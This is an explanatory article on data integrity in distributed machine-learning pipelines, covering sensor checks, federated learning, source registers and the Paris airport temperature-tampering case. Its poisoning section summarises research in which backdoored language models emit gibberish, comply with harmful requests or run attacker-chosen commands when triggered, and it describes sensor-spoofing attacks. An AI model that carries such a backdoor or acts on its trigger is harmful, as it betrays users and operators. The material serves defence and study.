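# Data integrity in distributed machine learning: sensors, external APIs and data exchange between organisations

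## How outside data reaches a model and what integrity means

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. In a distributed system, many of those examples, and many of the inputs the model later acts on, come from sources its operator does not run, such as field sensors, another company's data feed or a partner's records. Data integrity, in the narrow sense common in security engineering, means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. Operators usually also want the data to come from its stated source and to be accurate, and a technique that detects changed data may not detect data that was wrong from the start.

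### One temperature reading

Suppose a food distributor trains a model to predict which chilled shipments will spoil. One input is the air temperature in a cold store owned by another company. A probe on the wall measures 4.1 °C. The cold store's owner controls where the probe hangs, how often someone recalibrates it and who can reach it. The probe sends the reading by radio to a gateway, a small computer that collects readings from dozens of devices, discards obvious glitches and forwards the rest. An installation contractor maintains the gateway. The reading then goes to the servers of the probe's manufacturer, which offers it to customers through an API (application programming interface, a fixed address and format through which one company's software requests data from another's). The manufacturer may convert units, average by the hour or fill gaps, and customers see only the result.

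A logistics partner downloads the hourly averages, joins them to its shipment records and keeps the combined table in its own database. The reading first enters a system the distributor controls when the distributor imports that table, a step engineers call ingestion. The distributor's staff then mark each shipment as spoiled or sound, add the rows to the training set and train the model.

A source is any device, service or organisation that supplies data and that an attacker could compromise separately from the others. This one column of numbers has four sources: the probe, the gateway, the manufacturer's service and the partner's database. In *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) list threats to devices: theft, jamming, altered firmware, sensor spoofing (giving the instrument a false physical signal), and stale or replayed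 telemetry, where old readings arrive as if they were new. They consider gateways attractive targets because a single gateway may combine the contributions of many devices.

### Integrity, authenticity and veracity

If an intruder on the gateway changes 9.1 to 4.1 before forwarding it, that is a failure of integrity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary of security terms, defines *data integrity* as the property that data has not been altered without authorisation in storage, in processing or in transit. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) also counts accidental change and loss as failures. Authorisation matters in both definitions, so the manufacturer's hourly averaging does not violate integrity. It changes the data and may hide ten minutes with the door open, but the customer agreed to it.

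Now suppose someone registers a laptop under the probe's serial number and sends invented readings. The readings arrive unaltered, but they are not authentic because they do not come from the probe. Checking authenticity requires checking integrity too because, as Shirey points out, nobody can verify the origin of a message that has changed since it was sent.

A value has veracity if it is true of the world. Suppose a night worker who has left the cold store's door open tapes an ice pack beside the probe. The probe correctly measures 4.1 °C at its tip, but the room is at 12 °C. The reading is authentic and unaltered, but it is false as a record of the room's temperature. Shirey's nearest term is "correctness integrity", which he warns is neither well known nor precisely defined. He distinguishes it from "source integrity", which is trust in data based on trust in its sources and in the procedures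 for handling it. Operators often have to rely on source integrity instead. The distributor cannot watch the cold store in person all night, so it decides how far to trust the company that runs it.

Official documents do not all define "integrity" the same way. In joint guidance on securing the data behind AI systems, NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) adopt a US intelligence community definition that also covers the data's origin, its history and its consistency with rules about other data. A supplier's guarantee of "integrity" may or may not include these properties.

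### Hashes, signatures and trusted execution environments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and for practical purposes any change to the file produces a different string. Someone who recorded the string earlier can recompute it and compare the two to check whether the file has changed. This comparison does not detect tampering if an attacker can replace both the file and the recorded string.

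A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key, which is a secret number. Only the holder can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature is therefore evidence of both integrity and authenticity, as long as the private key stays secret.

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend using enclaves to keep sensitive information unaltered during computation. Many enclaves can also issue an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies which program produced an output.

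These protections cover data only from the point at which they are applied. NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry describes assurance that data has not changed since the signature was created. If the manufacturer signs readings at its API, the signature doesn't cover anything that happened at the gateway. If the probe itself signs them, the signature covers the gateway but not the ice pack. These checks also only detect changes. Shirey notes that preventing them would require an error-free system that no malicious user could access.

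### Attack, accident and drift

Data is often wrong without anyone having tampered with it. Shirey groups deliberate tampering and malicious software under "corruption", together with human error, hardware and software faults, and natural disasters such as a power surge from lightning. A loose wire and a saboteur can put the same false number into a training set, but only the saboteur can adapt to the check that caught it.

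Drift is a change over time in the statistical properties of the data that reaches a working model, so that it no longer resembles the training data. If the cold store installs a stronger compressor and runs two degrees colder, the temperature readings are still accurate, but the model is out of date. NSA, CISA and partner agencies also use the term for upstream changes that the training data did not reflect, such as a supplier switching from miles to kilometres.

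The agencies suggest using the pace of change to tell drift from attack, since gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be interference. This seems a reasonable first guess but a weak test, because the agencies' own example of changed units is abrupt but not malicious, and an attacker who knows the rule can move slowly.

Attackers can also exploit retraining, the remedy for drift. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy, describes detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on fresh operating data because a plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can poison the detector so that it misses the real attack.

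Data from honest sources also differ, which is called heterogeneity. Sensors in a freezer at −20 °C and a banana store at 13 °C may both be accurate. Dang and colleagues warn that when participants' data differ strongly, honest contributions can already look like outliers, and malicious ones become harder to detect.

### Three ways to train on several organisations' data

How much an operator can check depends on what its partners hand over. Take four shipments:

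| Shipment | Hours in cold store | Mean temperature (°C) | Shelf price (€) | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4.1 | 6.50 | no |
| 2 | 85 | 4.4 | 6.20 | yes |
| 3 | 41 | 3.8 | 9.00 | no |
| 4 | 52 | 7.9 | 8.70 | yes |

In the simplest arrangement, every organisation sends its part of the data to one operator, which trains the model centrally. The operator can read, compare and delete individual rows. However, the organisations have to hand over their raw data, which they may be unable or unwilling to do with medical or commercial records.

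In federated learning, participants keep their data and exchange only what the training needs. *HASSLE* (2025), a paper on attacking one form of federated learning, describes the two main variants as ways of splitting a single table, either horizontally or vertically.

In horizontal federated learning, the participants hold the same features (columns) for different cases (rows). *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of healthcare providers that record similar things about different patients. In the table above, one distributor would keep shipments 1 and 2, and another would keep shipments 3 and 4. A server sends both distributors the current model. Each trains it on its own rows and returns an update, which contains its proposed changes to the model's internal numbers. The server merges the updates with a formula called an aggregation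 rule, and the cycle repeats.

Dang and colleagues write the goal as finding parameters *w* that minimise

*f*(*w*) = *p*₁*f*₁(*w*) + *p*₂*f*₂(*w*) + … + *p*ₖ*f*ₖ(*w*)

where *f*₁(*w*) is the model's average error on the first participant's data, *f*₂(*w*) its average error on the second's, and so on for all *k* participants. The weights *p* add up to 1. The server's operator never sees the data behind any of these terms and has only the participant's word that an update came from real records.

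Vertical federated learning divides the columns among participants, who hold different data about the same cases. *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a bank and an e-commerce company in the same city whose customers largely overlap. The bank has data on income and spending, and the e-commerce company has data on browsing and purchases. *Federated Learning* (2025) outlines an example with more participants, in which a national social insurance system draws on healthcare providers, banks, retailers' loyalty programmes and social networks. In the table, the cold store would hold the columns for hours and temperature, and a retailer would hold those for price and spoilage.

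Usually one party holds the labels, here the "spoiled" column, and the others supply only features. The parties first match their records. *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) mentions private set intersection for this, a cryptographic method that finds the cases the parties have in common without disclosing the rest. In the widely used design that *HASSLE* describes, each party then runs its own columns through a small local model and sends the output, a list of numbers called an embedding, to the party with the labels. That party combines the embeddings, computes the error and sends back the corrections that each local model learns from.

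The partners exchange embeddings in the same way whenever the trained model makes a prediction. A vertical partner therefore keeps influencing results after training ends, whereas a horizontal partner's involvement can stop with its last update. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* that real-world deployment was still limited and that some common practical situations had few or no workable algorithms.

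### The attacker's aims and the two moments of attack

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning attacks occur during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the model's parameters, which a participant in federated learning can do by sending a malicious update without touching any data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model already in use so that the model gets it wrong. The ice pack could be used for evasion, to get one warm shipment approved, or for data poisoning. If the cold reading from a spoiled shipment enters the training data, the error can affect later shipments too.

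Poisoners also differ in their goals. Some want to make a model so poor that nobody can rely on it. In an early example from the taxonomy, attackers wrote spam full of words from legitimate email, and the spam filter that trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Ordinary accuracy figures usually expose this kind of attack because overall performance falls.

A targeted attack affects only a few chosen cases. The poisoned spoilage model might pass one exporter's fish and work normally for everyone else, so its overall accuracy would hardly change. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". They mostly study clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them. The cold store would be in the attacker's position, since it sends temperatures and the distributor records what spoiled.

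A backdoor stays dormant until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. In the first published demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to the attacker's class. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The attacker normally needs access both during training, to plant the association, and afterwards, to present the trigger.

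NIST's taxonomy classifies targeted and backdoor attacks under "integrity violation", which means that the model produces the predictions the attacker wants. Authentic, unaltered data can cause this, so a pipeline may preserve data integrity at every step and still end in an integrity violation in NIST's sense.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The cases they document come from systems that kept learning from whatever outsiders sent. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of conversation with Twitter users. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware until the system misclassified it. In each case the attackers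 prepared their material after the model's release and relied on the next update to train on it. A distributor that retrains every month on the previous month's readings is open to the same kind of attack, though a slower one.

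## Listing the sources and estimating exposure

Before an operator can choose checks for outside data, it has to know every source that the data passed through. A source register is a table with one row per source. Each row records who controls the source, who could profit from falsifying it, which upstream supplier it shares with other sources, which checks it passes and which model outputs depend on it.

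### Filling in the register

The food distributor from the cold-store example could begin with one thing its model produces, the spoilage estimate for a shipment, and trace each input back to the instrument or person that first recorded it. The temperature column alone might produce these four rows:

| Source | Who controls it | Who could profit from false data | Shared upstream supplier | Checks it passes | Outputs that depend on it |
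|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall probe | Cold store's owner | The owner, who pays for spoiled goods | Same firmware as probes at 19 other stores | Yearly calibration | Estimates for 1 store |
| Gateway | Installation contractor | The contractor, if it wants to hide a fault | Same contractor at 11 other stores | None | Estimates for 12 stores |
| Manufacturer's API | Probe manufacturer | The manufacturer, if its probes fail often | Same cloud host as a rival manufacturer | Signature on each response | Estimates for 20 stores |
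| Partner's database | Logistics partner | The partner, who pays for late deliveries | Manufacturer's API | Row counts | Estimates for every shipment it carries |

The register lists the cold store's owner under both control and profit. The owner could falsify the reading without breaking into anything, and a signature from its own probe would not reveal that. A contract with a bonus for staying below 5 °C would give the owner a new reason to cheat, so the distributor should revisit the register when it signs a contract as well as when it installs equipment.

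The checks column should list only checks that somebody runs, and how much of the data's path each one covers. The manufacturer's signature, for example, covers the path only from the manufacturer's API onward. The gateway's entry, "None", is probably the most useful in the table, because twelve stores depend on that small computer and nobody checks it.

Shared suppliers are harder to find because a supplier may not disclose who supplies it. EU financial regulation offers a working model. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, insurers and other financial firms keep a register of their IT service contracts. The rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) require them to monitor chains of subcontractors. In one of the journal's templates, firms link the suppliers in the same service chain and rank them.

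The registers also let regulators see dependencies across firms. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's financial supervisors used the registers to find the suppliers the sector most depends on. They considered how much damage a supplier's failure would do, which important functions the supplier supports and how easily firms could replace it. The resulting list, ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), contains 19 companies. Most are cloud, telecoms or consulting businesses, but Bloomberg and LSEG Data and Risk sell market data. A single bank would have struggled to see this concentration from its own register. A food distributor has no supervisor to pool registers for it, so it has to ask its suppliers directly.

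### The chance of at least one bad source

Suppose an attacker compromises each source with probability *p* in a given year, independently of the others. All *n* sources stay sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one bad source is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1%, this gives 9.6% for 10 sources and 63% for 100. Over five years, the chance for 10 sources rises to 39.5%. The 1% is only an illustration, and few operators will have enough incident records to estimate their own figure.

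Now suppose the 100 feeds arrive through 5 aggregators, each of which collects and passes on 20 feeds, and that an attacker can attack only the aggregators, again with probability 1% each.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one bad feed | Expected number of bad feeds | Feeds corrupted per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 independent feeds | 9.6% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 independent feeds | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 feeds through 5 aggregators | 4.9% | 1 | 20 |

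The aggregators make a year with any bad feeds less likely, but many more feeds go bad when it happens. With 100 independent feeds, 20 or more would go bad in the same year less than once in a billion billion years, compared with about once in twenty years with aggregators. The aggregators are therefore more dangerous if the model can tolerate one bad feed but not twenty.

The 4.9% is also too low for most real pipelines because the probes behind the aggregators can still go wrong. If an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each of the 100 probes and each of the 5 aggregators, the chance of at least one bad feed is 65%. The expected number of bad feeds roughly doubles, to 1.99.

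Sources are often not independent, even when the register lists separate suppliers. Two manufacturers may buy the same radio module, or a contractor may use one password for all its gateways. In a hot summer, every cold store has the same reason to report temperatures lower than the real ones. For ten sources at 1% each, the chance of at least one bad source could be anywhere from 1%, if they always fail together, to 10%, if no two ever do. The formula's 9.6% is therefore close to the highest possible chance of at least one bad source, but it is a poor guide to how many sources will be bad at once.

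Attackers also choose their targets, so giving every source the same 1% chance of compromise can be misleading. If one of the ten sources is weak enough to have a 20% chance, the probability that at least one is compromised rises to 27%, mostly because of that source. Securing it would do more good than small improvements to the other nine.

### Why one bad source may be enough

The best evidence on whether other data dilutes a bad source comes from language models, and it suggests that dilution offers little protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter.

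The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. For the two smaller model sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained every set-up with three different random seeds, producing 72 models in all.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor in a model of any size. With 250, models of all four sizes learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack's success had depended on this share, the attacker would have needed more than 5,000 documents to affect the largest model as much as the smallest.

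Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the attack worked, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

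The pretraining result concerns a narrow backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure and does limited harm. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned data. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part, also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models.

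*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed two of these gaps. The researchers' backdoor made an agent, a model that issues commands on a user's computer, run a command the attacker chose, and it survived later training on clean data. With 0.1% of the original training text poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a test run only once. This more harmful behaviour apparently needed far more than 250 documents to work reliably.

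The threshold also varies widely in fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. In those runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% with only 23 poisoned examples, which made up 4.2% of the training set for an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a language model behaves. Both results suggest that a modest number of examples can be enough, but neither supports treating 250 as a safety limit.

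Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers has been getting any of their data into a training set, more than getting enough of it in. A supplier whose feed the operator imports every night can already get data in.

### What carries over to sensor readings and tables

Two hundred and fifty false temperature readings would not necessarily plant a backdoor in a spoilage model. The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a shipment record contains a handful of numbers. The researchers also point out that larger language models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on. A small model that an operator fits to a growing table may not behave the same way.

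Backdoors work on tabular data. In *CatBack* (2025), attacks on one dataset succeeded more than 80% of the time in most tests, and slightly more often as the share of poisoned rows rose. However, *CatBack* and *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) both express poison as a share of the training set, so their results do not establish whether a fixed number of poisoned rows would keep working as the table grew.

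Even if an attacker must poison a certain share of the training data, a single source may supply enough. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes backdoor attacks on simple models, such as logistic regression and random forests, trained on small images with at least 5% of the data poisoned. The backdoors worked on about 97% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. A supplier of one of 20 equally large feeds controls 5% of the data.

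A false structured record may break a known rule, which allows a defence that free text mostly lacks. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) describes a filter that can reject molecules that make no chemical sense. It can stop many crude poisoned records, but when the researchers designed an attack around its rules, every record passed.

The closest evidence on sensors concerns false inputs to a model that has already been trained. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, Google's AI weather model. They assumed that the attacker knew the model completely and controlled one of roughly a hundred weather satellites, and they kept every change within the data's normal noise. Across 100 populated places, the largest changes they allowed raised the two-day wind speed forecast by an average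 of 30.7 metres per second, enough to suggest a hurricane. Even under ideal conditions, their detector caught fewer than 3.1% of the manipulations.

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also misled AI forecasts with small changes to the starting data. Neither result means that a satellite operator could do this today. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished global grid that GenCast reads, which weather agencies compile from many instruments. They did not show that falsifying one satellite's raw readings could produce the same changes.

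### How honest differences hide false data

Whether an operator notices a false reading depends on what they compare it with. Suppose the temperature in one cold store has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.5 °C. If someone shifts a reading by 5 °C, it moves by 10 standard deviations, and almost any alarm would catch it.

Now suppose the distributor pools readings from freezers, dairy stores and fruit stores, and the averages of these sites vary with a standard deviation of 6 °C. The spread of the whole pool combines both kinds of variation:

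√(6² + 0.5²) ≈ 6.0 °C

In the pooled data, the same 5 °C shift is only about 0.8 standard deviations, well within the normal differences between honest sites. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off at a shift of 1.5 °C for the single store but only at about 18 °C for the pool.

Comparing each site with its own history solves this problem if the operator can trust that history. A new site has no history, and if a site has sent false readings since its first day, the history is false too. An attacker could also add 0.1 °C a week to the readings, which would produce an error of 5 °C in just under a year. If the operator compares each reading with the previous month's average, no single week would look unusual.

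The operator cannot make this comparison when partners do not share their rows. Dang and colleagues point out that a rule that screens out unusual updates in federated learning may reject an honest participant with unusual customers and may also miss a malicious one. They add that the guarantees behind such rules often weaken when participants' data differ strongly.

### When more sources help

More sources give an attacker more targets, but they can also be checked against each other. Suppose the distributor installs three probes from different manufacturers in the same room, and an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each one independently. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 3%, up from 1% with a single probe. But if the distributor uses the middle reading, one compromised probe cannot push the result outside the range of the other two. The attacker would have to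 compromise at least two probes, and the chance of that is about 0.03%.

The benefit disappears if the three probes share a weak point. If they all report through one service that an attacker compromises with probability 1%, the chance of a false result returns to about 1%. The room's owner could also falsify all three readings by putting an ice pack beside each probe. The distributor therefore has to check both the upstream and control columns of its register before it treats the probes as independent.

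The benefit of cross-checking outweighs the added exposure when several sources measure the same quantity, fail independently and normally differ by less than a harmful error. The operator must also be able to see each source's values. The added exposure outweighs the benefit when no two sources measure the same thing. This is common between organisations, which often share data because each has something the others lack. For example, one hospital's records cannot be used to check what another hospital recorded about different patients.

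Small falsehoods can get through even when many sources overlap. Weather agencies combine data from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, and Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the other sources would limit how far one satellite could shift any value. In their simulations, an attacker restricted to small changes could still hide Cyclone Amphan's rainfall from the forecast.

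## Accepting data from sensors

A sensor reading can go wrong in the air around the probe, inside the device or on the way to the operator. Operators need two kinds of checks, because a reading can pass every check of one kind and fail the other. The first kind tests the device and the message, using device identity, firmware, signatures and freshness. The second tests the value itself, using its range, rate of change and agreement with other readings.

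### Checks on the device and the message

The maker gives each probe an identity in the factory by creating a private key inside a protected chip and signing a certificate, a short file that links the matching public key to the probe's serial number. IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for such identities, also lets the buyer add its own certificate at installation. To check a probe, the distributor's server sends it a random number and verifies the signature on the reply. A valid signature shows that whatever replied holds the private key for that serial number, so a laptop registered under the probe's serial number would fail. However, the real probe would still pass if the cold store's owner moved it to a small fridge.

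Attestation checks the device's software. As the device starts up, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it, and the chip signs the resulting list. In RFC 9334, a design published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023, a verifier compares those hashes with reference values for approved software, and the operator uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. A match shows that the device loaded approved firmware, but that firmware may still have flaws, and an attacker who breaks in after start-up may leave the recorded hashes unchanged. Many cheap probes lack the hardware for attestation, so it is more realistic to require it of a gateway, such as the unchecked one in the distributor's register.

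A signed reading shows that the holder of the probe's key signed those exact bytes. The signature should cover the unit, the time and the serial number as well as the temperature, or someone could change those fields without invalidating it. Signing also uses energy, and a common type of signature takes up 64 bytes while a temperature fits in two, so a battery-powered probe might sign an hour of readings at once.

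Another option is a message authentication code, which is shorter and takes less computation but requires the sender and receiver to share a secret key. The code still protects the radio link, but the distributor could use the key to forge any reading it claims to have received, so the code would be poor evidence in a dispute with the cold store's owner.

Freshness checks detect replayed messages. An attacker without the key can still record signed readings on a cold night and resend them on a warm one. RFC 9334 describes several ways to detect this. The device can include the time in the signed message, which works if its clock is right. It can instead include a random number that the operator has just sent. This needs no clock, but it shows only that the device signed the message after receiving the number, and the measurement may be older. A server can also regularly send a new marker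 to all devices, and each device includes the latest one in its signed messages.

A counter in each signed message also lets the recipient detect replayed messages from repeated numbers and lost or deleted readings from missing ones. Detecting deletions matters because an attacker who cannot forge a cold reading may still be able to block a warm one. If the manufacturer fills the resulting gap with an average before customers see the data, customers cannot tell that a reading is missing.

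### Checks on the value

A range check rejects values that the instrument or the place could not produce. Limits based on the place are better. For example, the DS18B20, a cheap and widely used digital thermometer, can measure from −55 to 125 °C, and it returns exactly 85 °C if a gateway reads it before its first measurement. A check based on the instrument's range would accept that value, but one based on the place would reject it, because no working cold store is that hot. Passing a range check shows only that a value is possible. The 4.1 °C from the probe with the ice pack would pass, because it is one of the most ordinary readings the distributor could receive.

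A rate-of-change check compares a reading with earlier ones, and the result depends on the interval. A steady temperature rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes, or about 0.42 °C a minute, would not exceed a limit of 3 °C between readings one minute apart, but it would exceed a limit of 3 °C in any 15 minutes. A separate check for readings that never change catches a stuck sensor. A rate-of-change check can flag real changes, such as those caused by an open door or a storm, and it misses false readings that change slowly enough.

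Checking whether sensor variables agree relies on physics. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a percentage of the maximum at that temperature. The maximum is higher in warm air, so relative humidity falls when a heater warms air without adding water. Warming the air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C reduces relative humidity to about 73% of its earlier value, for example from 60% to 44%.

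If someone changes only the temperature figure in a database, the humidity stays at 60%, and the amount of water in the air appears to rise by more than a third in a few minutes. The dew point, the temperature at which the vapour would begin to condense, appears to jump from 9.1 to 13.8 °C. An operator can check for that jump automatically.

In a cold store, the compressor's power use can serve as a check on the temperature probe. If the probe reads 4.1 °C while the compressor runs at full power for hours, someone should inspect the store. Measurements that agree with each other may still all be wrong.

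A neighbour check compares a sensor's readings with those of nearby sensors. A simple version subtracts the median of the neighbours' readings from the sensor's own and records how much that difference normally varies. If the difference normally stays within 1 °C, a difference of 5 °C stands out even when the whole region is unusually hot. A large difference does not prove tampering, since a thunderstorm can cool one airport and miss the next.

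### The Paris airport readings

In April 2026, the French weather service, Météo-France, reported suspected tampering with its weather station at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used the station's daily maximum to settle bets on the temperature in Paris.

*France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that the temperature on 15 April reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, and humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. The station had recorded a similar jump, of about 4 °C, on 6 April. Each jump set the maximum for the day. Bets on the two days came to about $1.4 million, and one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the maximum on 15 April would not be 18 °C.

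Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded similar temperature changes. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company and had set up alerts for extreme swings, describes the first spike as "an isolated jump, at one single station" in *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, a New York Times report published in The Spokesman-Review.

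The table applies the checks to two possible explanations. It supposes that the station has its own key and signs its readings.

| Check | What a pass shows | Someone heated the air at the probe | Someone changed only the temperature figure in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | The sender holds the station's key | Pass | Pass |
| Attestation | The station loaded approved software | Pass | Pass |
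| Signature | The message has not changed since signing | Pass | **Fail** |
| Freshness | The message is not an old copy | Pass | Pass |
| Range | The value is possible in Paris in April | Pass | Pass |
| Rate of change | The value moved no faster than expected | **Fail**, if the limit covers 15 minutes | **Fail**, if the limit covers 15 minutes |
| Agreement with humidity | The two values fit each other | Pass | **Fail** |
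| Agreement with neighbours | Nearby stations saw something similar | **Fail** | **Fail** |

The drop in humidity on 15 April is more consistent with heated air than with an altered temperature figure, unless the station calculates humidity from temperature. Météo-France also told DL News that it based its complaint to the airport police on "physical findings" concerning one instrument, as well as on the sensor data. Together, the humidity drop and the physical findings suggest a heat source near the probe, but the evidence is thin.

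The first spike may have been different. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) cites the meteorologist Paul Marquis on 6 April and mentions no accompanying change in wind or humidity. If the airport's own instruments also recorded no such change, the first spike would have failed the humidity check too.

Online theories about the cause include a hair dryer and a lighter. Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, calls the hair-dryer story unverified, and Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, write that nobody has confirmed the exact cause. In July, France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, wrote in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that weather sensors "may have been hacked". It added that the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation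 on 4 May, but it named no method or culprit.

The accounts also differ on details that affect the checks. The Spokesman-Review reports that the second rise was from 61 to 72 °F (about 16 to 22 °C) over half an hour, which a limit of 3 °C in 15 minutes would only just catch. Ta Nea gives a rise from 18 to 22 °C. Mealha dates the second spike to 19 April. According to The Straits Times, Polymarket switched that day to readings from another airport, Paris-Le Bourget.

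Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, quickly flagged both spikes, as Kennedy and colleagues report. Polymarket still let the bets stand and, according to Mealha, refunded nobody. An alarm does little good after someone has acted on the reading, so a pipeline should hold suspicious readings until a person has looked at them. It should also keep the original values, since deleting every odd reading would remove real storms from the data. Polymarket's new arrangement still depends on one station, so it too lacks a check against neighbouring stations.

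None of these reports connects the readings to a machine-learning model. If a model had used them, the effect would have depended on how its operator summarised each day. A spike that rises steadily by 5 °C and falls steadily back, all within one hour, adds 2.5 °C to that hour's average but only 0.1 °C to the day's. The daily maximum on 15 April, by contrast, rose by 3.1 °C, from 18.8 to 21.9 °C. Averages are therefore harder than maximums to falsify by tampering briefly with a sensor. A spoilage model may still need the maximum, because a short warm spell can ruin fish.

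### Falsifying the input before the signature

In a digital thermometer, the probe turns heat into a small electrical signal, an amplifier strengthens the signal, a converter turns it into a number and a processor signs the number. Someone who heats the probe with a hair dryer or cools it with an ice pack interferes before any of these steps, so the signature can't reveal the tampering.

An attacker may be able to change a temperature reading without changing the temperature. In *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors* (2018), Fu and Xu use the term "transduction attack" for exploiting a sensor's physics to control what it reports. In *WALNUT*, Trippel and colleagues (2017) played sound at the resonant frequency of the tiny moving parts in accelerometers. The chips reported movement while they lay still, and a cheap loudspeaker made a fitness tracker count false steps. In *Trick or Heat?*,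 Tu and colleagues (2019) aimed radio interference at devices that control temperature, including an infant incubator. The devices' amplifiers turned the interference into a steady voltage, which the devices treated as a change in temperature.

Shielding and filters make such attacks harder. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle also makes them harder, because the same sound or radio signal is unlikely to mislead both sensors in the same way. *PyCRA* (Shoukry et al., 2015) proposes another defence for sensors that send out a signal and measure what comes back. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments, and anything it still receives must come from elsewhere.

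An ordinary thermometer sends out nothing, so it can't use this method. It also needs physical protection, because someone can change its reading with a heater or an ice pack. At the Paris airport, a one-metre fence separated the station from a public road, and no camera covered the area, according to Clubic. A better fence and a camera would probably have protected the station from someone with a hair dryer more effectively than any cryptography.

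Signing at the moment of measurement can also fail because of the device's own software. In 2025 Nikon added signed photographs to its Z6III camera under C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin. That September, a user showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could turn an unsigned picture from another camera into a signed image. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Checks on identity, software and signature would all have passed, because the user needed no stolen key or altered firmware to make the approved software sign something the camera had not captured.

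A gateway could have the same weakness. Many gateways store readings during a network failure and forward them later. If the gateway signs whatever is in its storage, anyone who can write to that storage can obtain valid signatures for invented readings. Revoking the gateway's certificate would then cast doubt on its genuine readings too. The operator should record which certificate covers each reading, so that it can at least find the affected ones.

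### False readings that agree with each other

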